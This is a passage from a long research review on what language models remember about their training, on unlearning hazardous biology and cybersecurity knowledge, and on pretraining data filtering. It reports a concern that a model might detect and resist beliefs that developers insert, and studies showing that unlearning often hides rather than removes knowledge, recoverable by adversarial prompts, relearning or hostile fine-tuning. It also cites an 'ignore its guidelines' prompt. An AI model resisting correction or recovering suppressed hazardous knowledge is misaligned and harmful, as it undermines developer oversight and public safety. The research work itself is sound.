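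Pretraining leaves some traces of order. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026) measured the loss of finished models on their training batches and used the resulting curve to show how retention varies with a batch's place in training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not test whether the direction they found also reveals something about pretraining order, but they think it might, because even a direction calculated from sets 5 and 6 put the four older sets in the right order.

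### From a signal to a report

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model itself could use the information that the probes read. They took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it on 80% of the aliases to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On the remaining aliases, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The extra training taught the model what A and B meant but could not have taught it which stage the held-out names came from, so the model must have drawn on something the original training left in its weights. The researchers do not claim that models use this information in normal operation, and it is not known whether a model could report it without special training. A model may also have the information without being able to apply it, as Siavoshian and colleagues found with dated facts.

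An accuracy of 80% sounds more useful than it is. The test had equal numbers of early and late names, but in practice nearly everything a model knows will be old. Suppose one fact in 100 is new, and the model's reports are right for 80% of new facts and 80% of old ones. Among 10,000 facts, it correctly reports 80 of the 100 new ones as new. It also reports 1,980 of the 9,900 old ones as new. The chance that a report of "new" is right is

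0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4%. The table gives the same chance for other cases.

| Share of facts that are new | Reports 60% accurate | Reports 80% accurate | Reports 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 14% | 31% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 8.3% |

If one fact in 100 is new, reports would have to be 99% accurate for a report of "new" to be right even half the time.

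Developers can insert a belief into a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the concern that a model might detect that such a belief is recent and resist it. For a single belief, the signal they measured would produce far too many false alarms. A group of beliefs inserted together would be easier to detect. If a model judged whether each of 20 facts from the same training run was new, with 80% accuracy and independent errors, it would label about 16 of them new when all were new. It would label about four of them new when all were old. However, something would first have to identify those 20 facts as a group, and the model's errors on facts about the same subject would probably be correlated.

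### Recognising a name

Several other abilities are easily mistaken for source memory. The most similar is recognizing that a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this ability in Gemma 2, a family of open models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

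In all four categories, one component was active mainly for known names and another mainly for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. When the researchers strengthened the component for unknown names, the chat version of the smaller model refused to answer almost every question about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the component for known names, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. This signal therefore affects whether the model answers, which no one has shown for the training-order signal.

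The signal indicates that the model can probably recall facts about a name, but not which text supplied them. It is also not a reliable sign of whether the name was in the training data, because a name that appeared there once might still count as unknown by Ferrando and colleagues' definition.

Yet the two signals may be related. Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated a direction that separates names the model had trained on from names it had not, and found that this direction also ordered the trained names by stage. They suggest that the detection of known names may be a by-product of a richer record of time, or that both may reflect some form of confidence. The apparent record of time could also be a finer measure of familiarity. By the end of stage 4, names from set 1 were indistinguishable along their main direction from names the model had never seen, as one would expect if familiarity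 fades. Another direction still separated the two groups, so the fading was not complete.

### Describing trained habits

Models can also describe habits that they acquired in training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code and found that it could state "The code I write is insecure", although they had never trained it to describe itself. The statement is a consequence of training, but it expresses general knowledge of how the model behaves now, like K.C.'s knowledge that his parents owned a cottage. The model could make it without remembering any training example, just as a person can know that they are impatient without remembering any occasion when they lost patience.

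The mechanism appears to need no memory of the training examples. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that an adapter of rank one is enough to produce such self-descriptions. An adapter of this kind changes a weight matrix W to

W + u·vᵀ,

where u and v are single lists of numbers. For a matrix with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, that is 4,000 new numbers next to 4 million existing ones. The same study could reproduce the whole effect by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activity. A fixed list is the same whatever the question, so it cannot look up one training example rather than another. It seems to push the model towards a habit and towards the matching description at the same time.

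If self-descriptions depend on present habits, they should change when the habits do. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in unrelated conversations. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. Before and after each round of fine-tuning, the models rated themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a scale where 1 is the most misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training, then fell to 0.19 after the corrective training.

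Vaugrante and colleagues asked models only about their current traits, so their results do not show whether a model could remember its training and report that it used to behave worse. The self-ratings also did not match current behaviour exactly. After the corrective training, the trivia models still scored 0.43 for harmful behaviour but rated themselves at 0.14. The ratings may also have been part of the new behaviour rather than a description of it, since a model trained to give bad answers might give a bad answer about itself.

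Self-reports are much worse at predicting finer differences in behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with measured rates in nine kinds of test. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions, but the models did at least as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models seem to have a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves in particular. They also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general.

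Other findings are more favourable. Binder and colleagues (2025), as described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on the correct answers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) draws on this and similar work to argue that models' self-reports are "not mere confabulation". That may well be true of reports about a model's habits and its confidence in an answer, but a model can report both accurately without any information about when or from what it acquired them.

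Blandfort and Pawar also tried fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the fine-tuning changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This information about their past was accurate, but it came from a written record rather than memory, as a person might learn from a school report that they used to talk in class.

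### Reproducing post-training data

A model can also output the contents of its training without any sign of recognising them. Post-training, the later phases that turn a language model into an assistant, uses examples with special markers that show whose turn it is to speak. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the markers that open a user's turn and let it continue. The researchers expected it to produce text similar to the post-training examples, because the markers appear only in that part of training. They could check this because OLMo's developers have published the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning.

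The results were often much closer to particular examples than a general resemblance would explain. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice problem on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with the same correct answer and nearly the same worked solution as a training example, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.70 on a standard measure of letter-by-letter similarity, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorized text, but 0.99 on a measure based on meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that matching by letters misses at least nine-tenths of what they could extract. They also used extracted text to train another model, which recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance.

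The markers work somewhat like returning to a place, which can bring back a person's memories of what happened there. They also link the text to one phase of training, which is the kind of information the source test is meant to detect. But this link exists only because the markers were included in the examples, and it would not exist if the developers had used the same markers throughout training. The model also writes the problem as though a new user were asking it, and nothing in the output distinguishes a remembered problem from an invented one. Researchers occasionally describe models that seem, in their written reasoning, to search for similar evaluations from training, but these anecdotes are weak evidence unless they are checked against the training data.

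### Self-descriptions supplied by developers

A chatbot may have been trained to produce the statements it makes about its own training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) counted common phrases of self-description in the data behind two families of open models. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, the 383-billion-token collection used to train Pythia. It occurs about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,700 times per billion in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning examples.

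The resulting self-descriptions were unstable. The smallest OLMo 2 assistant answered no in 23 of 25 attempts when asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. Without the turn markers, it referred to itself as an AI in 5% of answers, down from 34%. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion weights, so larger assistants may be more consistent, although training could also produce that consistency.

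Statements about time have a similar origin. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models with ten prompts about what year it is. After pretraining on data up to 2023, the answers varied by prompt, and the average for each model and stage fell between 2011 and 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, all ten prompts produced the same year, and later training hardly changed it. A model that confidently names a year may therefore be repeating what a small set of examples taught it, without access to the date of its training.

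### Whether classification is remembering

A sceptic can accept all of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' measurements and still deny that the model remembers anything. Training leaves marks that vary with time, and a probe reads them, much as a forester can date an old fire from a tree's rings without concluding that the tree remembers the fire. On this view, fine-tuning the model to answer A or B merely builds a second probe inside the model from thousands of labelled examples.

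Šekrst's paper offers a way to make the objection more precise by arguing that a report is evidence for a state only if the state helped produce the report. One can test this by asking whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the question the same. A stock phrase such as "as an AI language model" fails this test because the developers chose it without examining the model's internal states, and the model would produce it whatever those states were.

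The reports of training stage do better. The names were random strings and the sets were otherwise similar, so if a held-out name had been in the other set, the model would probably have given the other answer. The experiment in which a set moved along the line after a repeat also supports this, because the researchers changed the history and the signal changed with it. But they measured that change in the model's internal activity and did not test whether the A-or-B reports changed too. The tree comparison also fails in one respect, because the model could answer for names absent from its lessons in reporting, while a tree cannot use its rings to answer a question about a fire the forester has never asked about before.

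This evidence suggests that a model can have a limited form of source memory for subjects, but the sceptic is right that this falls well short of remembering an event. A thermometer also passes the counterfactual test, since its reading would differ if the temperature did. The model's reports depend on how much it trained on a name as well as when, and they came only after training on that very question, so the question was never unexpected, as it can be in tests of animal memory. A person who judges from a vague sense of freshness that they heard a name last week is doing something similar, but can often go on to recall who said it. A more convincing result would come from a model that had no training in reporting stages but could tell which of two documents about the same subject it had learned from first, after later training had covered that subject again.

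## Whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or only its recall

Ordinary models keep little record of which document taught them what, so developers cannot look up a document in the weights and delete it. Instead, they use unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. People want models to unlearn private letters, copyrighted novels, and knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

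If recall and general knowledge are separate in the weights, letters and novels are the easy cases because each is a particular text. A developer might stop a model from reciting one with little effect on anything else, much as the curvature edit stopped most of OLMo-2's recitation. Hazardous knowledge, however, is mostly general. Textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts may all explain how a common type of software flaw works, and a model that has learned this can apply it to questions worded unlike any of them. A model that lost only its memory of the documents would be like K.C., unable to recollect a single geography lesson but still good at geography. Even a complete separation of recall from general knowledge would therefore not let a developer remove a hazard, because that would require separating hazardous knowledge from harmless knowledge of the same field.

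### What removal would mean

The natural standard for unlearning a letter is a model retrained from scratch without it. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers look for a cheaper procedure with the same result. The retraining standard is too weak for a hazardous fact, because a model retrained without one textbook that contains the fact would still learn it from others.

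Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter one. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine that it had happened in 1949 and that the training texts gave that date. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the weights it leaves should not differ predictably between the two cases. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

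I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose researchers trained many models, half with each date, and then had all of them unlearn it. Someone free to inspect the weights in any way should still guess a model's date correctly only half the time. A model that has merely learned to refuse the question fails, because the date still affects its weights. The condition makes sense only for facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as which of two neighbouring years is right.

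### The support behind a fact

A training example can reveal a fact without stating it in full. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) imagine a company that wants a model to forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Another training example values Acme's largest strategic investment of the year at about $850 million, so removing the sentence about the purchase still leaves the price.

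They define a fact's support set, which they call its support closure, by measuring what happens when training leaves out one example at a time. Let M(f) be how well a model f can still produce the fact, for instance the share of test questions about it that f answers correctly. For an example z_j that the removal request does not name,

Δ_j = M(f) − M(f₋ⱼ),

where f₋ⱼ is a model trained in the same way without z_j. The support set contains the named examples and every other example whose Δ_j reaches a small threshold ε. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions about the purchase correctly and ε is five percentage points. If training without the investment sentence lowers the score to 80%, that sentence belongs to the set. If training without a sentence about Acme's canteen gives 89%, that one does not.

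This definition works worst for facts that many documents support. If 50 news reports give the price, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a Δ_j near zero and falls outside the support set, even though together they are the reason the model knows the price. Counterfactual memorization gives common software licences a low score for the same reason. The definition also measures Δ_j while the named sentence is still in the training data, so it can miss a backup source that matters only once that sentence is removed. A definition based on groups of documents would suit hazardous knowledge better, but there are far too many groups to test.

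Computing even the one-at-a-time version would require a new model for every training example, so Khan and colleagues approximate it. They link examples that are similar in meaning, mention the same names or values, or call for similar changes to the model's internal activity. Then they spread a score outwards from the named examples:

r = (1 − ρ) · Pᵀ · r + ρ · s.

Here r lists the scores, s puts all the starting weight on the named examples, and P sets how much of its score each example passes to each neighbour. ρ controls how strongly the scores stay concentrated near the named examples. A named example A might be linked only to B, with B linked equally to A and C. If ρ is 0.5, the scores settle at about 0.58 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.08 for C, and an example with no links gets zero. Training then makes the model forget the named examples and, less forcefully, their highest-scoring neighbours.

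Khan and colleagues tested unlearning on GPT-2 Medium using profiles of invented authors. When they targeted only the named examples, the model still gave something very close to the deleted answer in about 93% of test prompts. Targeting their neighbours as well reduced that to 47%. A rival method reached 38%, but it raised the model's perplexity on text it was supposed to keep to 79, far above the limit of 10 that they set for a usable model.

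Deleting more of the facts that support a target fact tends to damage more of the nearby knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) selects which supporting facts to delete with a minimum cut, the smallest set of removals that breaks every chain leading to the target. For example, a model that knows Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's full brother can work out that Ann is Cara's mother, so forgetting that third fact requires removing one of the first two as well. With 236 forgetting examples in each condition, this selection improved forgetting for all five methods tested on a model with 27 billion weights, but lowered the score for nearby knowledge every time. In the most favourable case, forgetting rose from 0.716 to 0.883 and nearby knowledge fell only from 0.924 to 0.891. With gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely, forgetting rose by 0.055 and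 nearby knowledge fell by 0.112. If the target were a hazardous topic, the nearby knowledge would include much of ordinary biology or network security.

### MUSE, TOFU and WMDP

Three benchmarks dominate research on unlearning, and they test different kinds of forgetting.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Measure of forgetting | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | News articles or Harry Potter books | Word-for-word reproduction and, separately, questions about the content | A model retrained without the texts |
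| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors | Answers to questions about them | A model trained without those authors |
| WMDP | Hazardous topics in biology and cybersecurity | Multiple-choice questions with four options | 25%, the score from guessing |

Of the benchmarks TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, only MUSE separates recitation from factual knowledge. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. A model first learns all of them by fine-tuning and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. WMDP comes closest to the problem of hazardous knowledge, but a score of 25%, the level of random guessing, shows only that a model no longer picks the right answers, even though it might still know them.

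### Forgetting the text and forgetting the facts

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) compares seven unlearning methods on MUSE's news articles and finds that the results differ between MUSE's factual and recitation scores. The paper measures a model's usefulness by its ability to answer questions about other articles. On the factual score, every method lost at least a third of that usefulness before the model answered questions about the unlearned articles as poorly as one retrained without them. On the recitation score, the paper's own method, PINT, matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of the usefulness. Gradient ascent kept 83%, and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a fixed random pattern, kept 68%.

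Both comparisons used the same articles and the same measure of usefulness, so for most of these methods, removing recitation does seem to reduce usefulness less than removing knowledge. The difference may be tiny for RMU, because 68% is barely more than two-thirds, the most a method could keep when judged by the factual score. Length may also explain part of the difference, as it may have for the curvature edit.

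PINT works on the link between a model's internal activity and the next token. To recite a text, the activity Z at each position has to carry information about the token X that follows. Shkabrii and colleagues measure this with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero exactly when Z and X are independent. Training lowers HSIC on the text to forget and keeps the activity on other text close to what it was. They prove that

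EM − EM⊥ ≤ C · √HSIC(Z, X).

Exact memorization (EM) is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. EM⊥ is the share it would predict correctly if the true tokens were drawn at random from the same material. C measures how abruptly the model's predictions change as Z changes. In a simplified example from TOFU, the original model predicts all nine tokens of an answer about the jobs of an author's parents, so EM is 1. After PINT, it misses "florist", "game" and "developer", and EM falls to 6/9 (about 0.67). It still predicts words such as "was" and "a", which require no memory of the author.

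The bound covers only the tokens of the texts used for forgetting. It guarantees nothing about differently worded questions about the same fact, so even a very good score on the bound is mainly evidence about recall.

Shkabrii and colleagues also removed the trace of particular training examples. Researchers can add random noise to some examples and later test whether the noise still correlates with the model's gradients. After PINT, the test no longer detected the noise, and the model kept 91% of its ability to predict clean text, compared with 63% for the best competing method. However, random noise, like the random labels in the image experiments, is probably much easier to separate than a real document.

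In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then applied unlearning to the occupations of 256 of them. Both PINT and RMU brought accuracy on those occupations close to guessing. RMU also reduced accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT left it at 97%. Damage to related knowledge can therefore result from an imprecise unlearning method, and does not by itself show that two facts are inseparable in the weights.

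PINT also did well on hazardous topics. On a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 0.2 points. These results do not establish that the knowledge was removed, because, as Shkabrii and colleagues caution, passing current benchmarks does not prove that nobody can recover the information.

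### Right answers behind low scores

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined released models that other researchers had put through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They found that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures from Shone and Dunlap's test of 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions. The usual method scores the letter the model chooses, but Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. A model might choose letters at random and still give the right answer a probability twice as high as any other. By this second measure, 14 of the 23 models ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly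 before unlearning.

Unlearning blocked answers in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text acted as a trigger that disrupted the model's computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and later layers suppressed it. According to 新智元, the methods that looked successful on the usual score relied on the trigger. When Shone and Dunlap reversed one component of the change made by unlearning in models from two of the methods, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. The component was the same for every question, so reversing it could not have supplied the individual answers.

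Ranking is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because the right answer may rank first simply by sounding the most natural of the four, as Jane Austen's own wording did in the membership tests. But a model with no knowledge and no such clues would rank the right answer first only about a quarter of the time, well short of most. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may retain it in a form that ranking doesn't detect.

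Deeb and Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without looking inside the models. They took sets of facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had models unlearn all of them. Then they retrained each model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. This is a relearning test like Zhou's, except that the retraining facts were no help in guessing the test facts, so any large recovery had to come from information still in the weights. They calculated

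recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities nearly intact. Some of the facts came from a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Unlearning had mostly made these facts harder to reach, much as ordinary training can block access to old facts without erasing them.

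The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 80% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. On questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the 88% to about 83%, which would still mean that most of the information had survived.

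There are signs that unlearning looks more robust when the facts come from recent fine-tuning than when they come from pretraining. In the TOFU benchmark, models learn about fictional authors by fine-tuning, so a method that does well there might do worse on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

Even on TOFU, unlearned models often leak the facts they were meant to forget when prompts are designed to draw them out. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The two methods that change only the prompt stopped working as the number of authors to forget grew. Several of the other four, which change the model itself, scored above 0.91 on Forget Quality, TOFU's measure of how closely a model's answers resemble those of a model that never trained on the authors. But when another model wrote prompts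 to draw out the forgotten facts, 72.8–84.3% of the answers leaked information, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Unlearning therefore prevented at most about a sixth of the leaks.

By contrast, ordinary questions in seven other languages produced leaks only 2.95% of the time. Someone who simply asked about an author the model was trained to forget would seldom learn anything. That may be enough for some privacy requests, but it is poor protection against misuse.

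The results come from a small test of 40 questions about two authors. A judge model scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a leak. Human judgments matched the judge model's in only seven of ten cases. The comparison figure of 87.5% also comes from a model that had learned about the authors. Giving the same prompts to a model that had never learned about them would show how many of these leaks were lucky guesses.

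Forgotten facts can also remain usable in ordinary reasoning. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, cite a model that could no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but could still name the continent his country is in. They tested several kinds of indirect question and calculated the share of its original accuracy that a model lost:

loss = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning.

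Loss is the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a loss of 75%. One unlearning method, applied to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, produced a loss of 63.5% on questions that follow a chain of facts, but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Some losses were negative, meaning the model answered those questions better after unlearning. The formula doesn't adjust for guessing, so the losses may vary partly because some kinds of question are easier to guess. Still, a developer who tested only direct questions could overestimate how much a model had forgotten.

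Newer methods have narrowed these gaps but not closed them. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports a method that withstood indirect and adversarial questions consistently better than other methods, but concludes that recoverability "is reduced rather than eliminated". *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods, one reason some developers prefer to keep hazardous text out of the training data.

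### What relearning can and cannot prove

Nobody can yet read all of a large model's facts directly from its weights, so the evidence for hidden knowledge is indirect. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore study unlearning in two-layer networks, which are small enough for researchers to inspect what they have stored.

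A test of unlearning can teach a larger model the knowledge the test is meant to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, presented on a UK AI Security Institute page, Feng, Xu and colleagues show that some tests give the model a lot of new information. If researchers retrain a model on a passage about a virus and then ask about that virus, a correct answer may come from the retraining. They also found that results vary considerably between tasks and that many tests rely on spurious correlations. They argue that current tests can therefore both understate and overstate the success of unlearning, and they recommend adding as little information as possible during a test and choosing tasks that reflect how people would use the model.

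The objection that retraining may reteach the forgotten material is strong against tests that retrain a model on that material itself. It is much weaker against Deeb and Roger, who chose retraining facts that would not reveal the test facts, and it hardly applies to Shone and Dunlap's ranking test, which involves no retraining. The objection about tasks applies more widely, because a model that ranks the right answer first among four might still be unable to produce it without being shown the options, and someone planning an attack would need the model to produce it.

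Relearning also depends heavily on the form of the sentences. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, had a model forget ten TOFU authors. The test questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. The researchers then retrained the model in one of two ways. It saw either other questions about the same ten authors, or questions in the same form as the test but about authors it was supposed to remember. They measured how similar the wording was with

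similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer string),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other. "Born in Rome" and "Born in Nice" have 12 characters each and differ by three changes, so they score 0.75. On average, the questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

Questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names than questions about the same authors. In one case, after 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on questions about other authors restored some names, while questions about the same authors restored none. This is surprising because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names, but it resembles the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that a model trained on a fact in one direction often cannot use it in the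 other.

An earlier benchmark had concluded that retraining restores more unlearned knowledge when the training text is closer to it in topic. Yoon and colleagues found that the benchmark had used more training updates for some datasets than for others. With equal numbers of updates, most of the advantage of related text disappeared, and a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia recovered about as much from meaningless Latin filler text as from passages about Harry Potter.

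Filler text cannot teach a model about Harry Potter, and practice at naming one author cannot supply the name of another, so the models probably still had these facts. Unlearning seems to have suppressed their answers to a particular form of question until practice with that form restored them. Deeb and Roger retrained and tested their models with multiple-choice questions, so their 88% may partly depend on that shared format. Training in a different form might have recovered less.

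Yoon and colleagues also found that when they reworded the questions in many different ways before unlearning, the model forgot faster, lost less of its general ability and recovered much less in later training. The relearning test cannot show whether the model had lost the facts or had only stopped recalling them for more kinds of question. That would take a different test, such as comparing the probabilities the model gives to possible answers with those from a model that had never learned the facts.

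### How a fact was learned

How hard a fact is to remove also depends on the texts the model learned it from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", and varied only how the training texts presented them. They then made the models unlearn some of the facts and measured how much of the rest the models retained at each degree of forgetting.

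Facts taught in three wordings were harder to remove than facts taught in one. Unlearning worked better when the facts to keep had three wordings, and also when both the facts to keep and the facts to remove did. This last result fits the biography experiments, in which varied wording led a model to attach facts to people's names. Knowledge organised that way may be easier to target.

The layout of the texts also affected how hard facts were to remove. Removing one fact that the model had learned from a passage was much harder if the model had to keep other facts from the same passage. It was easier if each fact had its own sentence, and easier still to remove everything the model had learned from a passage.

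These findings suggest conflicting predictions about how well unlearning would work on hazardous knowledge. Training data usually expresses both hazardous and harmless knowledge in many wordings, which is closest to the condition in which unlearning worked better overall. But a chapter on infectious disease may explain how a virus spreads and how to treat the patient in the same paragraph, which is the hardest layout for unlearning. Wu and colleagues worked only with fine-tuned models, so it is unclear which effect would be larger for knowledge from pretraining.

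### Forgetting without a record

A theoretical result suggests another reason unlearning often falls short. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) consider a developer who has only the trained model and the examples to forget. They prove limits on how closely such a developer can match a model retrained without those examples.

Suppose, for example, that a program has to decide which numbers count as high. It is trained on 3, 5 and 9, all labelled high, so it stores the smallest, 3, and labels anything from 3 upwards as high. If it must then forget the 3, it should end up storing 5, as a program retrained without the 3 would. But it did not keep the 5, so it cannot work out the new boundary. To handle any such request correctly, it would have to keep all three numbers. Radić and colleagues show that for simple threshold learners of this kind,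 the information needed for unlearning can be as large as the entire training set, although ordinary training keeps only one boundary point.

A developer who still has the training data can avoid this limit. If the data is unavailable, a model that has kept only general knowledge may not contain enough information to determine what it would have learned without a particular example. Exact forgetting would then require a record of individual training examples, which is what people concerned about privacy least want a model to have.

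## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training

Developers can prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge during training, or make it store that knowledge in weights they can later delete. They then don't have to search a finished model for the knowledge among weights it also uses for everything else. But correcting a mistake may mean training the model again.

### Filtering documents

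The simplest method is to delete hazardous documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They had a language model list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons, then discarded every training document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a gentler version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged for the last stage of training, and about half were kept. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

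Filtering had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues first had to repair the biology part of WMDP, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on it. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones scored about the same as guessing.

The effect also survived a lot of further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the biothreat documents for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left their hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned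 the material, because training on Wikipedia text can bring back suppressed knowledge but can hardly teach a model virology.

Still, one of these attacks took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text in its context window. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still use text that contained them, much like OLMo-2 after the curvature edit. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who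 both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored documents with a classifier and trained models with and without those it rated as harmful. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of above-chance knowledge that remained was

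(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67,

so filtering removed about a third of it. But the unfiltered model had so little of this knowledge that a third amounted to 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning or hazardous text in the prompt would bring the ability back. They also found that good classifiers do not always make good filters. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents slightly raised the hazardous score when they added it as a second check.

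Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weights model (Fortune, 2025). According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

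### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document to remove one hazardous sentence also discards the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked medical tokens, and the training program replaced them with a placeholder and left them out of the loss.

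Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better in larger models.

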